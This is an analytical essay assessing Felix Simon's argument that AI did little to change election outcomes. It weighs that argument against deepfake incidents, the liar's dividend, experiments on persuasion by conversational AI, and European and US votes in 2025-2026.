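The second row assumes that half of the 200,000 viewers support the candidate under attack. The candidate loses only one vote for each supporter who stays at home, but the fake can influence all 100,000 supporters instead of only the undecided. The New Hampshire calls were an attempt to keep voters at home.

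The last row represents a much more persuasive medium. Joshua Kalla later helped test one. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that chatbots raised support for an immigration policy by about 20 points, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video.

### Other threats to elections

The second half of the article covers effects of AI other than changed votes. Simon and his co-authors grant that AI can deepen existing inequalities and narrow the range of views people encounter, and they call the use of AI to harass female politicians "deplorable". They also accept that people may lose trust in elections if they believe AI is manipulating them.

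They then list threats that they say have nothing to do with technology, including stopping large numbers of people from voting, intimidating election officials and voters, attacking journalists and politicians, weakening checks and balances, and restricting free speech and protest. In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay add unfair campaign finance, purges of the electoral roll, and election authorities that are not independent. They write that such violations probably carry greater risks than anything AI can currently bring about.

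The ranking is plausible, because removing someone from the voter roll prevents them from voting, while a deepfake rarely changes a vote. But neither text measures the two kinds of threat on a common scale. The two also overlap, since people can use AI to intimidate election officials or harass journalists, and the list includes politicians who spread falsehoods, which AI can help them do. Simon and Altay later acknowledged that AI might strengthen older methods of control in authoritarian countries.

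### Technology as a scapegoat

Simon and his co-authors write that politicians and public intellectuals often single out technology as a cause of democratic decline. Some politicians find it easier to blame AI than to face scrutiny or improve the institutions that could hold them to account, while others find fixing a technology more attractive than dealing with deeper problems.

The article's examples do not establish these motives. Viola Amherd, then president of Switzerland, warned at Davos that AI makes false information more credible, and Pope Francis made a similar point, but nothing in the article shows that either was avoiding scrutiny. Sadiq Khan called for a review of Britain's Online Safety Act after the riots of August 2024, but in the quoted remarks he blamed algorithms and the speed of misinformation, not AI-generated content. He had also been the target of a deepfake.

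Simon and Altay give a fairer account in 2025. They still mention political opportunism, but add that technology companies benefit when people think their products are powerful, and that bold claims attract attention and funding. They also recognise that many people who raised the alarm had seen digital technology do harm in their own countries.

### The costs of alarm

Simon and his co-authors warned that exaggerated stories about AI could confuse the public, reduce trust in reliable news and institutions, and distract from more lasting problems. Simon and Altay later added that governments might respond with sweeping laws that restrict legitimate speech.

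*Don't Panic Yet* cites a 2024 study by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch for the effect on trust, but its other evidence is mixed. In a survey about the 2024 American election, four out of five people were worried about AI and election misinformation, and those who followed more news about AI worried more. This is only a correlation, and worried people may look for such news. Another study did not find a general loss of trust, since alarmist coverage of misinformation lowered trust in news on social media but raised trust in printed news.

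Fakes can also reduce trust without alarmist coverage. Simon and Altay describe a small German experiment in which people who had seen deepfakes found all types of media less credible, even after the researchers told them the content was fake. If trust falls after an election with both deepfakes and warnings about them, it will be hard to tell which caused the drop.

The article's argument is also in tension with itself, because if people resist persuasion and judge new information by what they already believe, alarming stories about AI should not change their attitudes much either. Simon and Altay seem to have noticed this, since they wrote in 2025 that they did not want to be alarmist about alarm, and that its effects were probably small compared with the other causes of a decades-long decline in trust.

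The claim about distraction has even less evidence behind it. *Don't Panic Yet* includes charts showing that news coverage of AI and elections has grown since 2022, but these cannot show that reporters or legislators would otherwise have spent that time on voter suppression.

Alarm may also have done some good, because it gave companies, officials and journalists a reason to prepare, and some acted. Google restricted what Gemini would say about elections, and American regulators fined the consultant behind the New Hampshire calls. If such measures discouraged others from making fakes, the fears that the article calls exaggerated helped keep the 2024 elections calm.

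The 2024 article does not consider this possibility, but in 2025 Simon and Altay conceded that the concerns might have been beneficial and contributed to the outcome. They added that overreacting to AI's risks might do less harm in the long run than underreacting. They did not estimate how much the precautions achieved, so the quiet elections of 2024 cannot show how much damage AI would have done if nobody had raised the alarm.

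## Simon's assessments after the elections, tested against later studies and votes

### The Financial Times story of December 2024

In late December 2024 the Financial Times published "How we were deepfaked by election deepfakes", a look back at the election year for which it interviewed Simon. According to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Images and Deepfakes Had Little Effect on 2024 Elections*, he told the paper that although Photoshop has existed for ages, "we still largely trust photos". The remark fits his view that people judge a picture mainly by who publishes it, which would limit the harm from an easier way to fake pictures.

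Besides the counts of viral fakes, the story reported that only about one Briton in 20 recognised any of the most widely shared political deepfakes from around the British election. It also reported that mentions of deepfakes in X's Community Notes, the corrections users attach to posts, followed the release of new image generators more closely than they followed elections.

Gizmodo's *Deepfakes Barely Impacted 2024 Elections Because They Aren't Very Good, Research Finds*, another summary of the story, attributes the small effect to poor quality. That explanation holds only until the generators improve. Simon's explanation does not depend on quality, since a skilled Photoshop user could already make a convincing fake. But Photoshop cannot imitate a voice, and the best-known fakes of 2023 and 2024, in Slovakia and New Hampshire, were audio recordings.

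The story also reported that social media users mistook real images for AI-generated ones more often than the reverse, which PetaPixel took as a sign of "healthy skepticism". The finding comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. Its researchers Jacobs, Meyer and Frances-Wright (2024) drew nearly the opposite lesson in *Disconnected from reality*, writing that playing down AI's impact on the American election might be "a flawed assessment".

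They coded a random sample of 300 posts from X, YouTube and Reddit in which people discussed the election and mentioned AI. Users who judged whether something was real got it wrong 52 per cent of the time, usually by calling authentic material fake. In one case, an X user claimed that an AI detector had rated a recorded phone call from Joe Biden to Kamala Harris as 98 per cent likely to be artificial. The post drew five million views. The company behind the detector said the user had tested a different clip.

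Every post in the sample mentioned AI, and people rarely post to say that an ordinary photograph looks real, so the 52 per cent is not an error rate for voters in general. The study does little to refute Simon's remark about photos, but it shows that false accusations of fakery can reach millions of people.

### The liar's dividend

Such accusations matter because of the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. If a real recording shows a politician taking a bribe, he can say that AI made it, and his supporters have a reason to keep believing him because everyone knows AI could have. This works even if nobody makes a deepfake, so counting deepfakes cannot measure it.

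Most of the examples in the study by Jacobs and colleagues show ordinary users, rather than politicians, dismissing material from the other side. In about 45 per cent of the posts that discussed AI in general terms, users accused a candidate, party or group of voters of using it systematically to deceive. A lying politician could exploit this kind of doubt, but the study does not show that any politician gained from it.

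In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay accept that the risk is real and cite limited evidence that the tactic can help politicians. They doubt that AI adds much to it, because politicians have always found excuses and an excuse works mainly on people who already trust the politician. Their argument is plausible for photographs but less so for audio, because "that isn't my voice" was a weak defence before anyone could clone a voice in minutes.

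Altay and a colleague pooled studies of more than 194,000 people in 40 countries and found that people are good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. Simon and Altay use this to argue that persuasion is hard, but the same excess of scepticism also makes false denials more believable.

### How the 2025 essay changed the case

*Don't Panic Yet* developed from the MIT Technology Review article, though McBride appears only in its acknowledgments. Simon and Altay answer six arguments. Three of them, about the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation, go back to *Misinformation reloaded?* in 2023. The other three concern chatbots as sources of information, doubt about what is real, and people's relationships with AI.

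They cite surveys in which the share of people using generative AI for news rose from 5 per cent in 2024 to 7 per cent in 2025. They accept that chatbots make mistakes about elections, but argue that friends and relatives do too, and people cope. Companies can also make a chatbot refuse certain questions or link to its sources. The comparison with friends is incomplete, because a popular chatbot can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, far more people than a friend's mistake would reach.

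Later tests gave mixed results. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, as Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. But most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves, so a voter who asks a chatbot whether a clip is genuine may not get a sound answer.

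Simon and Altay expect an AI companion to agree with its user more often than it changes the user's mind. They concede that they cannot rule out manipulation by the companies that run these systems, but argue that regulators would object and that all but the subtlest attempts would be discovered. Their critics fear those subtle attempts, repeated across millions of conversations.

The essay's conclusion is more careful than the article's statement that efforts to influence elections with AI "have not been fruitful". Simon and Altay write that current evidence "rules out strong, measurable effects" but does not exclude subtler ones. They reason that a mass swing would have produced a gap between polls and results. This reasoning, like the Turing Institute's comparison of the two, can rule out only a large shift.

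They also limit the claim to broadly democratic countries, where voters choose their rulers in competitive elections. In autocracies, they argue, the outcome is largely settled beforehand, and blackouts, surveillance and violence matter more than AI. This leaves out countries where elections are competitive but unfair, and they call for more research on those.

Finally, Simon and Altay explain the alarm as part of what the psychologist Amy Orben calls the "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics", in which people overreact to each new technology, as they did to radio. This history is a good reason to ask for evidence before accepting a prediction of disaster, but it cannot show that a particular prediction is wrong, because a justified alarm would start the same way. Simon and Altay allow that early concern can be reasonable, since a technology becomes harder to change once it is established.

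### Experiments in which people talk to AI

Most of the research behind the 2024 article concerned advertisements, leaflets and other one-way messages. The main scientific challenge to Simon's case since the elections comes from experiments in which people talk with a chatbot.

Kobi Hackenburg, whose earlier work on written messages had supported that case, led the largest of them with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated a political statement, talked to one of 19 AI models about it and rated it again. The models were instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. A control group had no such conversation.

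The average set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. One month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained. The researchers also measured what made an AI more persuasive:

| Change | Added shift in opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A conversation in place of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one of about the same size | 3.5 |
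| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| A model trained with ten times the computing power | 1.6 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

The last row supports what Simon had said about microtargeting. The first row is evidence against him and against Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), who reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues' result is the better guide because their sample was much larger.

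Models persuaded people mainly by making checkable claims, and the more they made, the more they persuaded. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. An AI system, whose ratings the researchers compared with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of all claims accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate when it was instructed to use facts, and 78 per cent when it was given other instructions. The most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, with about 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate.

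The falsehoods do not seem to make the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but changed no more minds. Inaccuracy looks like a by-product of making as many claims as possible. Simon and Altay had suggested that chatbots persuade by supplying facts, and so may be more persuasive when arguing for the side with better evidence. The experiment supports the first part of that idea but weakens the second, because voters evidently did not discount the weaker claims enough to cancel the advantage of making more of them.

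Hackenburg's participants discussed only policies. Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could also change opinions of candidates. They published the results in Nature in December 2025 as *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Their experiments covered the 2024 American presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics, and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants exchanged three to five rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one side.

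In the American experiment, with more than 2,000 participants, about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). Harris supporters moved towards Trump, but by less. In Canada and Poland the average shift was about ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs*. Roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month.

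A shift of a few points need not change a vote. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 out of 100 in Harris's favour still prefers Trump, and most of the movement has gone a month later. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American shift was "not a huge effect". The results from Canada and Poland are harder to play down. They suggest that research on American voters, which supplies most of the evidence for Simon's case, may understate the effects possible elsewhere.

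Lin and colleagues also found that the pro-Trump chatbot made less accurate claims than the pro-Harris one, according to reviewers' reports on *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who wrote a commentary for Nature, warned that such systems can spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when told to be truthful (Nature Asia, 2025).

### Simon's reply

In Transformer, a publication about AI policy, Simon responded to the AI Security Institute's study with the article *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*. He calls the study a landmark and accepts that AI models can change opinions. He still expects little effect on elections, because strong political beliefs are hard to shift and messages compete for attention. He adds that the researchers paid people to talk to the AI, and that outside an experiment people avoid or discount information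 they dislike.

The point about payment is a good one, and Hackenburg and colleagues make it too. They say it is unclear how far people would keep up demanding political conversations with an AI outside a survey. But their participants had to complete only two turns to be paid, and on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. Campaigns may find it harder to get voters to start a conversation than to keep them in it.

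*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites evidence that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and that these conversations can shift their views. It also cites reports that campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with voters. In its experiments, AI was more persuasive than expert humans, including champion debaters. Simon's objection is therefore strong against a chatbot that a party builds and hopes voters will visit, but weaker against one that people already use, if its owner decides to favour one side.

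His point about distrust has some experimental support, although distrust reduces AI's persuasive effect without removing it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive in discussions of economic misconceptions when participants had been led to see it as politically biased. But Lin's participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and many still shifted their views.

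Simon and Altay had also argued in the essay that AI companies were unlikely to let parties use their systems for targeted persuasion. The AI Security Institute's study makes that safeguard look weaker. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small model that anyone can download and used a second AI system to pick its most persuasive replies. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, enough to match an older version of GPT-4o. A party could run such a model without any company's permission, though it would still have to find people willing to talk to it.

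Simon ends with a different worry, that careless use of AI by governments, news organisations and politicians could reduce trust in them. He points out that many people already expect AI to make these institutions worse. That shows what people expect, not that they have lost trust yet, so the claim needs the same kind of evidence he asks of people who fear AI persuasion.

### The votes of 2025 and 2026 in Europe

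The elections since the essay appeared offer a rough test of Simon's expectation. They provide much better evidence of how much campaigns used AI than of what that use achieved.

Before the Dutch election of 29 October 2025, journalists found that two members of parliament from Geert Wilders's far-right Party for Freedom were behind a Facebook page of AI images attacking Frans Timmermans, the leader of the main left-wing alliance. Wilders apologised. Both Timmermans's alliance and Wilders's party lost seats in the election, and the centrist party D66 came first. The result does not show what effect the images had. D66 finished fewer than 30,000 votes ahead of Wilders's party, so even an effect too small for any poll to detect could have changed which party came first.

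During the Dutch campaign, the country's data protection authority warned people not to ask chatbots how to vote. In its tests, the chatbots recommended one of the same two parties in more than half of cases, largely regardless of the views the researchers had given them.

In Ireland's presidential election that month, a deepfake showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she was withdrawing and that the election was off. She won, but the result does not show how many of her supporters, if any, stayed at home because of the fake. Vijay Rangarajan, who heads Britain's Electoral Commission, said in October 2026 that a similar fake in a British election "will move a significant amount of votes". His claim is a forecast, and he has no measured effect to support it. Ball (2026) reports in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* that the commission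 is building a system to warn candidates quickly.

Hungary is harder to place in the essay's division between democracies and autocracies. The European Parliament called it an "electoral autocracy" in 2022, but its April 2026 election was a real contest. Fidesz, the governing party, used AI heavily against its challenger, Péter Magyar, but still lost. For example, a close adviser to the prime minister shared a video in which a fake Magyar promised to cut pensions.

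The defeat fits Simon's view that AI cannot easily overcome voters' other reasons for choosing a party. It does not show that the videos had no effect, because Fidesz might have done worse without them. The campaign supports his September 2024 remark that undisclosed use of AI by politicians was potentially the greater risk. In the Reuters Institute's *What fact-checkers in Central and Eastern Europe learnt*, published in October 2026, fact-checkers from Hungary and four nearby countries similarly recommended watching domestic actors closely, because these actors often produce the most viral and damaging disinformation.

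### The US midterms of November 2026

Walker (2026) reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that AI-generated advertisements spread during the US midterm campaign, including a deepfake from the Texas Senate race between Ken Paxton and James Talarico.

Their spread weakens one part of Simon's case. He and his co-authors had cited campaigns' modest use of AI in 2024, and Simon and Altay had argued in 2025 that habit and lack of skill would continue to limit it. For advertising, at least, those barriers were easing by the next election cycle.

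It does not overturn his claim about votes. A campaign has to pay to show people an advertisement whether AI or a film crew made it, and where AI only replaces stock footage, the main gain may be lower production costs. Comparing the results of campaigns that used AI with those of campaigns that did not would not reveal the effect either, because such campaigns differ in many other ways.

According to Walker, experts worried that voters would fall for fakes and also begin to doubt genuine material. The second worry is behind the liar's dividend, and the spread of AI advertisements does not show whether it came true.

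Simon and Altay also wrote that AI can hardly make an unknown source more trustworthy. An Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 tested this argument. As Ahmed describes, the operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write their articles, and tried to place almost 100 of these in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published them. The operatives could rely on the credibility of established outlets instead of their own, because AI produced work good enough to publish. It is unknown how many people read or believed the articles.

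On 2 November 2026, the day before the midterms, Badgi (2026) published an analysis titled *Deepfakes Are Dominating Global Elections, and Regulation Is Playing Catch-Up*. The title may fairly describe campaign material in some countries, but it does not show whether deepfakes changed votes. Bode and Groome (2026) were more cautious in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, written after researchers and policy experts met at Georgetown University a few days before the vote. They wrote that fundamental questions about the technology's effectiveness remained. A trial like the one Meta ran in 2020, with AI-made advertisements withheld from randomly chosen voters, could answer some of those questions.
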